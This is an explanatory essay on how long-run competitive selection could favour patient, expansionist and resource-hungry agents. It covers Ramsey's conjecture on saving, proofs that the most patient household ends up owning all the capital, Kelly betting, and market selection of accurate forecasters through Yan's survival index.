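# Long-Run Competitive Selection for Patient, Expansionist and Resource-Hungry Values

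## The claim and the terms it needs

Long-run competitive selection is the process by which agents of one kind gain a growing share of wealth, population or territory because they accumulate, multiply or spread faster than other agents do. The agents may be people, families, firms, states or, in some writings, machines. Several economists and futurists have argued that if this process runs long enough, most wealth, population or territory will end up with agents who care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, move readily into new places, and want a great deal of resources, whether or not anyone intends it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and gives the rise of farming as a past example. Farmed land fed more people than land used for hunting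 and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the foragers they displaced.

The idea has roots in Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay on population, which the Modern History Sourcebook excerpts. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wrote about settling space. These works concern the accumulation of people, capital and territory respectively, and an argument that works for one may not work for the others.

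### Discounting and patience

A discount rate, in the sense of pure time preference, is the yearly rate at which an agent values a benefit less because it comes later. A patient agent has a low discount rate. Someone with a rate of 5 per cent is indifferent between a concert tonight and a concert 5 per cent more enjoyable in a year.

Many writers define impatience in terms of goods, as Collins does in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*. Ramsey separated the discounting of enjoyment from the discounting of money, and only the first counts as impatience here. Anyone who can borrow and lend at 4 per cent will treat £100 now and £104 next year as equivalent, whatever their attitude to time, because they can swap one for the other. A student who expects a salary next year may prefer £100 today to £110 then without discounting the future at all, because the money does more good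 while the student is poor. Even at Ramsey's illustrative rate of about three-quarters of one per cent, an enjoyment today counts for twice as much as the same enjoyment a century from now, and at 3 per cent it counts for about nineteen times as much.

Patience is also different from foresight. Hanson (1997), in the mailing-list message *Re: Evolved Preferences*, pointed out that children spend almost all their time building skills that pay off years later, and that they do not need to look ahead to do this as long as their choices in effect give weight to later payoffs. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, modelled agents who are perfectly patient but can picture future events only through noisy mental simulations. These agents sensibly combine each simulation with their prior expectations, so they respond less to a distant benefit than they would if they saw it clearly,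 and they appear to discount the future. A worker who neglects a pension may care fully about life at seventy but be unable to picture it clearly. Patience is therefore hard to measure, because short-sighted behaviour does not by itself reveal a high discount rate.

### Selection

Selection is a change in the mix of traits in a population that happens because bearers of some traits grow faster, survive longer or copy themselves more quickly than others. On a lawn mowed every week, for example, daisies that flower below the blade set seed, while the mower cuts the flowers off taller ones. After enough summers most of the daisies are short, although no single daisy has shrunk and the gardener may never have noticed that there were two kinds.

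*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, reduced selection to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Lewontin did not specify what causes the resemblance. It could be genes, upbringing or custom, so the argument can extend to families, firms and states. If an investor lives indefinitely, the argument doesn't require offspring, only that the investor's habits last while the fortune grows.

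Selection also doesn't require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and if one divides faster, its share still rises. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) lists scarcity as a likely mark of competition, along with agents on both sides and victories that make later victories easier. Selection is broader than competition, since an agent's share can shrink even while the agent grows richer every year and never meets a rival.

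### Final and instrumental values

Final values are things an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental values are things it wants only as a means to something else. A commuter wants a bus ticket to get to work, the work for the wage, and the wage partly for evenings with friends. If asked what the evenings are for, the commuter may have no further answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a similar chain of questions to separate what is good in itself from what is good for the sake of something else. Here the distinction concerns only what agents want, whether or not those things are good, so an agent can have a final value that nobody else thinks worth anything.

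The distinction matters most for the appetite for resources. Carlsmith contrasts an agent that gathers resources in order to make something with a "locust-like" one that just wants to grow and consume. While both are gathering, an observer might be unable to tell them apart, and selection would not separate them either, because it acts on behavior. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, likewise describes evolved creatures as having beliefs and values that are "roughly behaviorally-equivalent" to accurate beliefs plus a desire for many descendants. In his account, humans have so far fit that description through a muddle of habits and desires, without holding the goal explicitly. A growing share of resource-gatherers is therefore weak evidence about what they ultimately want.

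### Separate traits and separate prizes

Patience, expansionism and resource hunger can occur in any combination, though discussions of the claim often treat them as a single temperament. A family trust may reinvest its income for two centuries and never buy land beyond the original estate. A prospector may cross a continent for gold and plan to spend it all by winter. A missionary order may found houses in forty countries and own almost nothing. In Hanson's colonization model, even settlers who have fallen far behind the frontier are in a hurry and pass up slow resource-extraction projects.

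To accumulate wealth without limit, an agent needs wants that never run out as well as a low discount rate. Ramsey's mathematics shows why patience alone is not enough. He assumed a maximum rate of enjoyment that wealth can provide, which he called Bliss. In his illustrative figures, a family reaches Bliss at an income of £5,000 a year. Below that income, a family that does not discount the future should save heavily, around £300 out of an income of £500. At Bliss it has no use for more income, so it stops accumulating however patient it is.

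Agents can also come to dominate in wealth, in numbers or in territory, and different traits can lead to each. Suppose three families of ten people each settle a large empty island, and each family starts with one valley and the same stock of goods. The Ashes have just enough children to replace themselves, never leave their valley, and reinvest so that their stock grows by 3 per cent a year. The Birches double in number every twenty-five years and spend everything they produce on raising children. The Cedars do not save or grow in number, but they fence off another valley every ten years. After a century the Ashes own about nineteen times the goods they started with, the Birches number 160, and the Cedars hold eleven valleys.

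Which family has won depends on the measure. Success on one measure can sometimes lead to success on another. The Ashes might buy land, and rents might make the Cedars rich if valleys ran short. But the Cedars might refuse to sell, and the Ashes might not want more children however much they owned. Evidence that patient investors end up with most of the capital therefore does not show whether they will have many descendants, and the fastest settlers of a frontier may be neither rich nor numerous.

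### The argument and where it can fail

With these terms the claim can take the form of an argument:

1. Agents differ in patience, in readiness to expand, or in appetite for resources.
2. These differences persist in the agents themselves, or pass to their heirs, copies or successors.
3. The differences cause differences in growth, and the more patient, expansionist or resource-hungry agents grow faster.
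4. The process runs long enough for gaps in growth to compound.
5. Nothing caps the winners' share.

Therefore patient, expansionist and resource-hungry agents come to hold most of the wealth, the population or the territory.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions applied to particular traits, and the conclusion follows almost arithmetically from all five. If one group grows at a rate *g*₁ and the rest at *g*₂, the ratio of the group's holdings to the rest's after *t* years is the starting ratio multiplied by *e*^((*g*₁ − *g*₂)*t*). A group that starts with 1 per cent of the total and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest will hold half of it after about 460 years and nine-tenths after about 680. The interesting disagreements are about the premises, each of which can fail.

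Variation is the easiest condition to grant among present-day people and states, but it is not guaranteed everywhere. Hanson's 1998 paper assumes both that settlers' values are diverse or mutable enough and that colonies have enough autonomy to act on them. Without autonomy, differences in values have no effect, just as a branch manager's patience makes no difference when the bank's head office sets every policy.

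Inheritance is less certain. A thrifty founder may have spendthrift grandchildren, and Assadi says a major reason the values of human societies change is that one generation dies and its successors disagree with it. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson warns that promoting something doesn't make the promoter's traits win unless its spread helps to reproduce the other traits that led to the promotion. If someone gets more and more people to use the colour purple, but this doesn't help to reproduce those other traits, the promoters dwindle, and eventually purple does too.

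Some of the sharpest disagreement is over how traits affect growth, because there are plausible arguments on both sides. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis, whom Hanson quotes, held that the limits of a finite system would weed out civilizations that could not give up material growth. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive, territorial civilizations do not last long once they have apocalyptic weapons. These are also selection arguments, but they conclude that selection works against expansionist values. Hanson objects that they rest on intuition about societies and lack a formal model, which is fair but does not show that they are wrong. *Evolution of Impatience* uses repeated games to show that patience can also be a handicap in dealings with others, because a player who cares about the future is open to threats of future retaliation. A shopkeeper who cares about next year's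 trade may pay a protection racket that one who cares only about today's takings would ignore.

The time selection needs depends on the size of the advantage. With an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point, the 460 years above become 4,600. Hanson's *Long Views Are Competitive* gives the example of a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals, which is fairly certain to survive the next year but much less certain to survive for decades. The trait must also remain advantageous. Assadi observes that fast technological change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so none has time to spread through the whole population, and expects selection to be stronger if technology ever levels off. For traits that change only when agents reproduce, the number of generations matters more than the number of years. *Space races* notes that settlement by long jumps involves few generations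 and so leaves less opportunity for selection.

This selection process does not appear to have finished. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that units able to plan for the distant future will eventually dominate, but concedes that human organizations today manage only modest plans on a scale of a few years. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he asks why nations, religions and other large alliances do not save more, since they outlive their members and could use high rates of return to buy future influence cheaply. Perhaps selection has not had enough time. Or such bodies may be unable to maintain a savings policy from one leadership to the next, in which case inheritance fails and more time would not help.

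Finally, something may limit the winners. Assadi names a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices, strong coordination among many states, and a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its competitors. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) likewise says the mix of future personalities depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Yet such limits may redirect selection without ending it. Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that if a government decides who may reproduce, the lineages good at winning its favour will grow. On that view, only a civilization-wide government that almost stopped change would be enough, and Hanson thinks the likely result, a slow rot, would be too harmful to accept.

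## How the most patient saver comes to own the capital

Economists have worked out the selection argument most fully for saving. In their standard model, households either live forever or are families whose members care about their heirs as much as themselves. The households differ only in their discount rates. The model has no risk, so differences in belief or in willingness to take risks don't matter. Under these conditions, the most patient household ends up owning all the capital.

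### The rule for consumption growth

Suppose a family earns 5 per cent a year on its savings and has a discount rate of 1 per cent. If it gives up £100 of consumption this year, it can consume £105 more next year, which is worth about £104 today after discounting. The family therefore gains by moving consumption into next year until an extra pound spent next year brings about 4 per cent less enjoyment than an extra pound spent this year.

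The general rule is:

growth rate of consumption = (*r* − *ρ*) / *θ*

Here *r* is the interest rate, *ρ* is the family's discount rate, and *θ* is the curvature of utility, the percentage by which the value of an extra pound falls when consumption rises by 1 per cent. Ramsey derived the top of the fraction in 1928 by showing that the value of an extra unit of consumption falls each year at the rate *r* − *ρ*. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, for which *θ* equals 1, so someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra pound. The family above would then raise its consumption by 4 per cent a year.

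A family whose discount rate is higher than the interest rate consumes less each year. In Ramsey's analysis, it exhausts its capital and then borrows until the interest on its debts leaves it just enough to stay alive.

### Two dynasties with a fixed return

Suppose two dynasties, the Elms and the Firs, start with £1 million each, have no wages, and earn 5 per cent a year on their capital however much they own. The Elms discount the future at 1 per cent a year and the Firs at 2 per cent. Because both have logarithmic utility and live off their capital, each spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. The Elms' fortune therefore grows at 4 per cent a year and the Firs' at 3 per cent.

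| Years | Elms' wealth | Firs' wealth | Elms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1 million | £1 million | 50% |
| 100 | £55 million | £20 million | 73% |
| 200 | £3.0 billion | £403 million | 88% |
| 500 | £485 trillion | £3.3 trillion | 99.3% |

The Firs live better at first, spending £20,000 a year against the Elms' £10,000, and the Elms' spending overtakes theirs only after about 69 years. After 500 years the Firs are still getting richer, although they own less than 1 per cent of the total. If the Elms had started with 1 per cent of the total, and their wealth had grown one percentage point a year faster than the Firs', they would again have needed about 460 years to reach half.

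As long as both families earn the same interest rate, its level doesn't affect the gap between their growth rates, which is the gap between their discount rates divided by *θ*. If *θ* were 2 for both, they would grow at 2 and 1.5 per cent, and the 460 years would become about 920. Curvature can also reverse the order. If *θ* were 2 for the Elms alone, they would grow at 2 per cent and fall behind the Firs at 3, because they would place little value on making rich descendants richer, even though they would still discount the future less.

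### When the return falls

A fixed return is hard to believe in once fortunes are this large. If capital accumulates while the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine or building adds less to output, and the interest rate falls. (If machines could do the workers' jobs too, this reason for a falling return would weaken.)

Suppose the interest rate starts at 5 per cent and the two families now earn wages as well. Both save, so capital grows and the rate falls. Below 2 per cent, the Firs' consumption starts to shrink and they run down their capital, but the Elms keep saving until the rate reaches their own discount rate of 1 per cent. The rate settles there because the Elms would add capital at any higher rate, while at any lower rate both families would consume their capital, making it scarcer and pushing the return back up. At 1 per cent the Elms hold their fortune steady, and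 the Firs sell off what they have left and live on their wages. In an economy with no other source of growth, curvature affects how fast this happens but not which family ends up owning the capital.

Ramsey warned that saving might take centuries to bring the interest rate down to the discount rate, because nobody can save much in a short time. If capital earns a constant third of output and does not wear out, the capital stock must grow about elevenfold for the return to fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

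Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, points out that the outcome is efficient and in one sense fair, because if the households begin with equal capital and earnings, none would swap its whole consumption plan for another's. The Firs consumed more in the early years. But if a household is a family spanning generations, the Firs born in year 400 did not choose their ancestors' spending, and Hayashi regards such extreme inequality between families as "definitely problematic".

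### From Ramsey's conjecture to proof

Ramsey ended his 1928 paper by considering families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. He argued that society would settle into two classes, with the thrifty enjoying Bliss, the upper limit on enjoyment, and the improvident living at bare subsistence.

The thrifty class could contain many families. Because each family stops accumulating when it reaches Bliss, the interest rate can stay above all their discount rates. In a country of 100 families where Bliss costs £5,000 a year and subsistence £200, ten families with discount rates below the interest rate would together receive £50,000 of the £68,000 national income. Ramsey described this resting state but did not show that an economy would reach it.

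Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied households that always want more and cannot borrow. As Suen (2012) explains in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, a household will hold a constant, positive amount of capital only if the interest rate equals its own discount rate. One interest rate cannot equal several different discount rates, so in the model's only steady state the interest rate equals the lowest discount rate, the most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else owns nothing and lives on wages.

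Bewley (1982), in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory*, reached a similar conclusion for a fixed number of immortal consumers who can trade in advance for goods at any future date (complete markets). The impatient do worse than in Becker's model because they can sell their future wages to pay for consumption now, and in the end they have almost nothing to live on.

Proving that an economy would reach Becker's steady state took longer. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) proves it for a model in which time is continuous, as in Ramsey's original, and nobody can borrow. The economy converges to the steady state from any starting point, and after a finite but possibly very long time the most patient household owns all the capital. This can happen in finite time because the other households can spend all their capital and live on their wages.

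The result is less secure when time is divided into separate periods. In *On Ramsey Equilibrium*, Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014) constructed an economy in which the most patient household runs out of capital infinitely often. They also found a condition that rules out such cases. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* describes it as a requirement that the highest income any household could have rises as the capital stock grows. Paying workers before production instead of after it also restores the result. These counterexamples depend on details of timing and on how steeply returns fall, so they give little reason to expect a different outcome in practice, and the result's assumptions about people are much easier to doubt.

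The most patient household does not need to be good at running a business, because it can rent its capital to someone who is. In *Time preference and productivity* (2026), households can also be entrepreneurs, and if lenders ask for little collateral, only the most productive household produces. Under stricter collateral rules, there is still only one producer, but it may be a less productive household.

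### Death, heirs and newcomers

Ramsey described one exception a page before the conjecture. Suppose people care nothing for their heirs, start work without capital, and spend their savings on an annuity before they die. Patient people save when young and impatient people borrow, so their wealth differs at any given age. But nobody leaves a fortune behind, so the patient saver's small yearly advantage cannot compound over centuries.

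Most owners of capital leave some of it behind when they die. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) models an economy in which everyone faces a fixed chance of dying each year, and the heir receives the fortune but draws a new discount rate at random. The risk of death makes people less willing to save, so with a return of 5 per cent and a 2 per cent yearly chance of death, only people with discount rates below about 2.9 per cent accumulate wealth. A patient person who lives long enough retires on investment income, while an impatient one eventually spends the inheritance and lives on wages. For given wages and interest rates, the distribution of wealth settles into the same spread-out pattern wherever it starts.

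If each new generation of Elms and Firs tossed a coin to choose between 1 and 2 per cent, both lines would grow at about 3.5 per cent on average. One might pull ahead by luck, but neither would have a lasting edge. Real heirs probably resemble their parents more than this, though not perfectly. Stefanski and Trew (2019) cite evidence that preferences persist strongly from one generation to the next, so the coin toss exaggerates how quickly a family loses its thrift.

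Parents also differ in how much they want to leave to their children. Borissov, Bosi and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous bequests and social inequalities*, modelled two types of family that differ in their altruism towards heirs. In their model, when the difference between the types is large, a higher general level of altruism goes with lower income inequality.

Fortunes also shrink when several children divide them, and they shrink less if the rich have fewer children. *Intergenerational transfers, differential fertility, and wealth inequality* models this effect and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has it all. Removing the difference in family size between rich and poor lowers the coefficient from 0.78 to 0.74, and also removing the wish to leave bequests lowers it to 0.69, so most of the inequality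 in the model remains.

Morelli, Nolan and colleagues (2025) found that inheritances in six rich countries generally reduce relative wealth inequality, although large ones increase it. A £20,000 legacy may double the wealth of someone who owns little. The size at which an inheritance starts to increase inequality is close to the tax exemption in Britain and Germany but far below it in Italy and the United States, where some inheritances that increase inequality therefore go untaxed.

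Even if nobody dies, population growth can keep the most patient households from ending up with all the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) adds newcomers who arrive without capital and whom existing households do not count as heirs, roughly like immigrants without savings. Capital per head then stays constant only if the established owners keep accumulating, which they will do only if the interest rate stays above their discount rate. The interest rate may then be high enough for somewhat less patient households to save too.

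Bouché and Pakhnin show that the economy can settle in either of two states, one in which the most patient households own all the capital and one in which ownership is wider. Introducing public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from the first to the second. The subsidy can do this even though it goes to the households that already own all the capital, because it also raises the return on saving, which can bring less patient households back into the market.

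### Taxes and the taste for wealth

Suen reports that Pierre-Daniel Sarte added progressive taxes to Becker's model in 1997 and found that several types of household then kept some wealth. Saving decisions depend on the return after tax, which is lower for the rich under a progressive tax. Suppose capital earns 4 per cent before tax. If the Elms are rich enough to pay 75 per cent on an extra pound of income and the Firs pay 50 per cent, the Elms keep 1 per cent and the Firs 2 per cent. Each family's return then equals its discount rate, so both hold their wealth steady. A flat tax would not have this effect, because both families would keep the same return. A progressive tax whose rates stopped rising at a top bracket would also do little to keep several types of household wealthy among the very rich, because everyone in that bracket would face the same return.

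Suen's own exception arises when people value wealth for the status it brings or as an end in itself. They count the pleasure of ownership as part of their return. The Firs, with their discount rate of 2 per cent, would keep capital paying 1.5 per cent if the pleasure of owning another £100 were worth 50p of consumption a year to them. That pleasure fades as a household's wealth grows relative to its spending, so each household settles at a different level of wealth. In Suen's calculations, a stronger taste for wealth makes the distribution of wealth more equal.

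That finding depends on everyone having the same taste for wealth. If only the Firs had it, they could keep some capital alongside the more patient Elms. If their taste were strong enough, they could push the interest rate below 1 per cent, and the Elms would sell instead. Wanting wealth for its own sake can therefore have the same effect as patience.

Suen and Hayashi both mention models in which households' discount rates vary at random over time, so that no household stays the most patient for ever. Drugeon and Wigniolle (2017), in *On impatience, temptation and Ramsey's conjecture*, assumed that resisting temptation lowers a household's utility, and found that several types of household commonly keep some wealth.

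If people grow less patient as they consume more, very different households can coexist, because each one's discount rate can adjust until it equals the interest rate. Andolfatto and Redekop doubt that people behave this way, since they see no tendency for wealthy people to save less as they get richer. The economist Irving Fisher suggested in 1930 that the rich are more patient, which would widen the gaps between households. In Hayashi's model, households can buy patience, for example through education. Those that start with enough patience and capital invest in both and grow richer, while the others stop investing, become less patient and lose what they have. Society again splits into two classes, although the richer class may include more than one household.

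### Why wealth today is spread more widely

Several of these exceptions hold at once in most rich countries. People die, and their heirs only partly resemble them. Income tax rates usually rise with income, governments carry large debts, and many young people and migrants start with almost nothing. Most households also live mainly on wages, so a family can lose all its capital and still live far above subsistence. The conditions for Becker's steady state fit a permanent endowment or a sovereign wealth fund better than they fit a family, provided successive managers keep to the same saving rule.

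Time may matter as much as any of this. If two savers start with equal fortunes and their discount rates differ by one percentage point, the more patient one takes a century to reach 73% of their combined wealth, even with no deaths or taxes. Few families have kept a fortune and saved steadily for that long, and wars or confiscations can interrupt those that do.

Differences in patience may nevertheless explain part of the inequality that exists. Suen reports that models based only on differences in earnings produce too little wealth at the very top, and that adding differences in discount rates brings them closer to the American figures. When Suen's own model includes a taste for wealth, it yields a large group with little wealth and a very small group with a great deal, much as in the United States. This is modest evidence because patience is hard to observe and modellers can choose its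 distribution to fit the data. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could reproduce any distribution of wealth by adjusting how patience varies across the population. A good fit therefore shows only that patience could have produced the pattern. Establishing that it did would require direct measurements of how patient the rich are.

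## Accurate beliefs and attitude to risk as further traits under selection

In Becker's model, which has no risk, the most patient household ends up with all the capital. If investments can fail, that household may lose everything by staking too much of its wealth at once or misjudging the odds.

### How much to stake

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A winning bet doubles the stake, and a losing bet forfeits it. Every pound staked on heads gains 20p on average, so a gambler who cared only about average wealth would stake everything each time. The first tails would ruin them, and only about six such gamblers in a thousand would get through ten rounds.

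Smaller stakes can also be too large. Someone who stakes half of £100 and wins has £150, but if they stake half again and lose, they have £75. Gains and losses multiply, so the long-run growth rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. For a gambler who stakes a fraction *f* each round, this is

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

The growth rate of wealth is highest at a stake of 20 per cent, where it is about 2 per cent a round. At a stake of 50 per cent the formula gives about −3.4 per cent. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule in the 1950s, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet won with probability *p*, the Kelly rule is to stake a fraction 2*p* − 1 of wealth.

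The typical result and the average result can be very far apart, as they are here for a gambler who starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds:

| Share staked | Typical (median) wealth | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £450 | £724 |
| 20% | £749 | £5,050 |
| 50% | £3 | £1.4 million |
| 100% | £0 | £8.3 billion |

The £8.3 billion comes entirely from the chance of 100 heads in a row, which is less than one in a billion trillion.

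This gap has misled people about groups of investors too. In 1991 De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that investors who take too much risk could prosper as a group, since a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to make up for the others' losses. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that this works only if the group is infinitely large. Suppose a million people stake everything on the coin each round. After 20 rounds about 37 of them have any money left, each is about a million times richer, and the group as a whole has 38 times its starting wealth. A million Kelly bettors would together have little more than twice theirs. But after 40 rounds the chance that anyone in the first group has any money left is only about 1 in 750.

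Firms face a similar danger. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes Dutta and Radner's result that a firm maximising the expected discounted dividends it pays keeps only a limited reserve, which a run of losses eventually exhausts. Firms that follow other rules can have some chance of surviving for ever.

People differ a great deal in how they bet, even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads, with winnings capped at $250. By their calculations, a player who steadily staked between 10 and 20 per cent of their money on heads would have reached the cap 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of the players did, while 28 per cent went bust. Eighteen staked everything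 on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. This suggests that selection would have plenty of variation to act on, although people may be more careful with their savings than with $25 from an experimenter.

Selection has the same effect on a bad stake whether it comes from a bad forecast or from boldness. A Kelly bettor who thinks the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time will stake half their wealth and slowly go broke. A more risk-averse bettor with the same mistaken belief (and a curvature of utility, *θ*, of about 2.7) will stake 20 per cent and do exactly as well as an accurate Kelly bettor.

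### When accurate forecasters drive out the others

The coin game has fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on prices, which depend on investors' beliefs and wealth. Milton Friedman and other economists argued in the 1950s that competition would remove people who act on bad information, so economists could treat the survivors as if they were rational.

Blume and Easley began to test this formally in a 1992 paper. According to Sandroni's summary in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, the agents who follow the Kelly rule eventually own everything. If nobody follows it, the best forecasters may not win, because a good forecaster can still bet badly.

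Blume and Easley's 2008 survey models the process with two investors who have logarithmic utility and the same discount rate. They trade claims that pay £1 if the coin lands heads and claims that pay £1 if it lands tails. One investor knows that heads has a 60 per cent chance, and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each divides their investment between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe. After heads, the first investor's wealth relative to the second's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and after tails it falls by a factor of 0.8. These multipliers are the same as the Kelly bettor's, so the accurate investor pulls ahead at the same 2 per cent a round. If the two start equally rich, a claim on heads starts at 55p (ignoring interest), halfway between their beliefs, and ends up near 60p. If neither investor were right, the one whose beliefs were closer to the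 truth would end up with nearly all the wealth, and the price would stay wrong.

Later results cover investors who choose how much to save and who have any ordinary attitude to risk. These results assume complete markets, in which people can buy or sell a claim on every possible event, and total output that stays within fixed limits. Sandroni proved that when investors have equal discount rates and some of them forecast correctly, only correct forecasters survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that only discount rates and beliefs determine who survives, so the Kelly bettor's special advantage disappears.

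Attitude to risk does not affect which investors survive, because of how they trade. Each investor sells claims that pay out in outcomes they think unlikely and buys claims that pay out in outcomes they expect. Suppose two investors have the same discount rate, but one gave the actual course of events a billionth of the probability that the other did. Once those events have happened, trade will have made an extra pound a billion times more valuable to the mistaken investor, relative to the other, than it was at the start. In an economy of limited size, this can only happen if the mistaken investor has almost nothing left, whatever their attitude to risk.

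Patience can make up for an error in beliefs only if the error is small enough. Suppose the Elms and the Firs, with discount rates of 1 and 2 per cent, trade claims on the outcome of a yearly coin flip. If the Elms wrongly think the coin is fair, their mistake has the same effect as adding as much as 2 percentage points to their discount rate. Their effective rate is then 3 per cent, higher than the Firs' 2 per cent, so they eventually lose everything despite being more patient.

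Blume and Easley found that among investors who all eventually learn the truth, those who start with fewer unknowns to estimate learn faster and so drive out the rest.

All this can reverse when markets are incomplete. In an example from Blume and Easley's 2008 survey, two investors can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other always believes it will triple their money. With the preferences in the example (*θ* is one half), a higher expected return makes people save more, so the accurate investor saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate investor has less than 2 per cent of their combined wealth after ten periods. The accurate investor cannot profit from being right because no security lets them bet against the optimist. With a *θ* above 1, the optimist would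 save less than the accurate investor and would fall behind. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but real savers are often in a similar position, since it is hard to bet against a neighbour who is too hopeful about house prices.

### Yan's survival index

In an economy that keeps growing, curvature matters again. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, combined patience, curvature and accuracy in one number, the survival index, and showed that only the investor with the lowest index survives. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, gives a more general formula. With Yan's assumptions it becomes

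survival index = *ρ* + *θ*(*μ* − *σ*²/2) + ½((*m* − *μ*)/*σ*)²

The first term, *ρ*, is the investor's discount rate.

In the second term, *μ* is the economy's average growth rate and *σ* is its volatility. Subtracting *σ*²/2 gives the typical growth rate, which is lower than the average because a few very good outcomes pull the average up. As in the riskless model, a high *θ* makes people save less when they expect to be richer later. If the economy typically shrank, a high *θ* would instead be an advantage.

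The last term is the penalty for error, where *m* is the growth rate the investor believes in. Because the error is squared, equal amounts of optimism and pessimism carry the same penalty, and halving the error cuts the penalty to a quarter. Higher volatility reduces the penalty because investors bet less on their beliefs when the risks are large.

Suppose the economy typically grows by 2 per cent a year with a volatility of 3 per cent. The Firs forecast correctly and have logarithmic utility, so their *θ* is 1. The table compares them with three versions of the Elms, with every term in percentage points:

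| Investor | Discount rate | Growth term | Error term | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firs | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Elms, accurate, *θ* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Elms, wrong by half a point, *θ* = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Elms, accurate, *θ* = 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5.0 |

The Elms beat the Firs only in the first version. With a *θ* of 1, their extra patience can offset misjudging growth by up to about 0.42 percentage points. But a mistaken investor with a *θ* of 0.3 would have a growth term of only 0.6, which would more than offset a half-point error. Yan found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with large, persistent errors dominate the market.

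A *θ* below 1 helps through its effect on saving, even though it makes an investor bet more boldly than Kelly advised. On the 60 per cent coin, someone with a *θ* of one half would stake about 38 per cent and barely grow. Blume and Easley explain in their 2008 survey that *θ* also governs how willing people are to let their consumption rise over time, and that it would affect survival in a growing economy even with no risk. Envy can have a similar effect. In Muraviev's model, some investors judge their consumption against a standard set by the economy as a whole, and if *θ* is above 1, those who care most about keeping up behave as if their *θ* were lower.

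### How long selection takes

When investors differ only in their beliefs, the mistaken ones die out in Yan's model, but Yan calls the process in the calibrations "excessively slow". The formula suggests that this is because the penalty for a mistake is small. In the economy above, it is about 0.35 points a year for an investor who is wrong by a quarter of a percentage point. If that investor starts with half the wealth and their only rival is accurate and otherwise identical, they will typically take about 630 years to fall to a tenth of the total. Luck also matters for a long time, and after a century the mistaken investor still has about a one in three chance of being ahead.

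*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for investors who learn but whose starting assumptions exclude the truth by a small margin. Against a rival who learns perfectly, the time they can expect to hold more than half the market grows at most with the inverse square of that margin, so halving the margin can quadruple the time. Against some slower learners, halving the margin can multiply the time by eight.

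Selection can be much faster when investors can bet on many assets. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) calibrates a model in which an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20 per cent loses almost 95 per cent of their wealth in about 25 years. If the assets' risks are independent, the losses from each error add up, so being slightly wrong about fifty companies can cost far more than being slightly wrong about the economy. Real investors can choose from thousands of assets, so this case is more realistic for people who act on all their opinions. It is less realistic for the many who don't, such as those who buy a little of everything and so make few separate bets.

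### Mistaken investors who survive

The models so far use a single parameter, *θ*, for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time, but a person can have one without the other. Someone might refuse every gamble and still be happy to live cheaply at thirty to live well at sixty. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains that recursive preferences give each attitude its own parameter.

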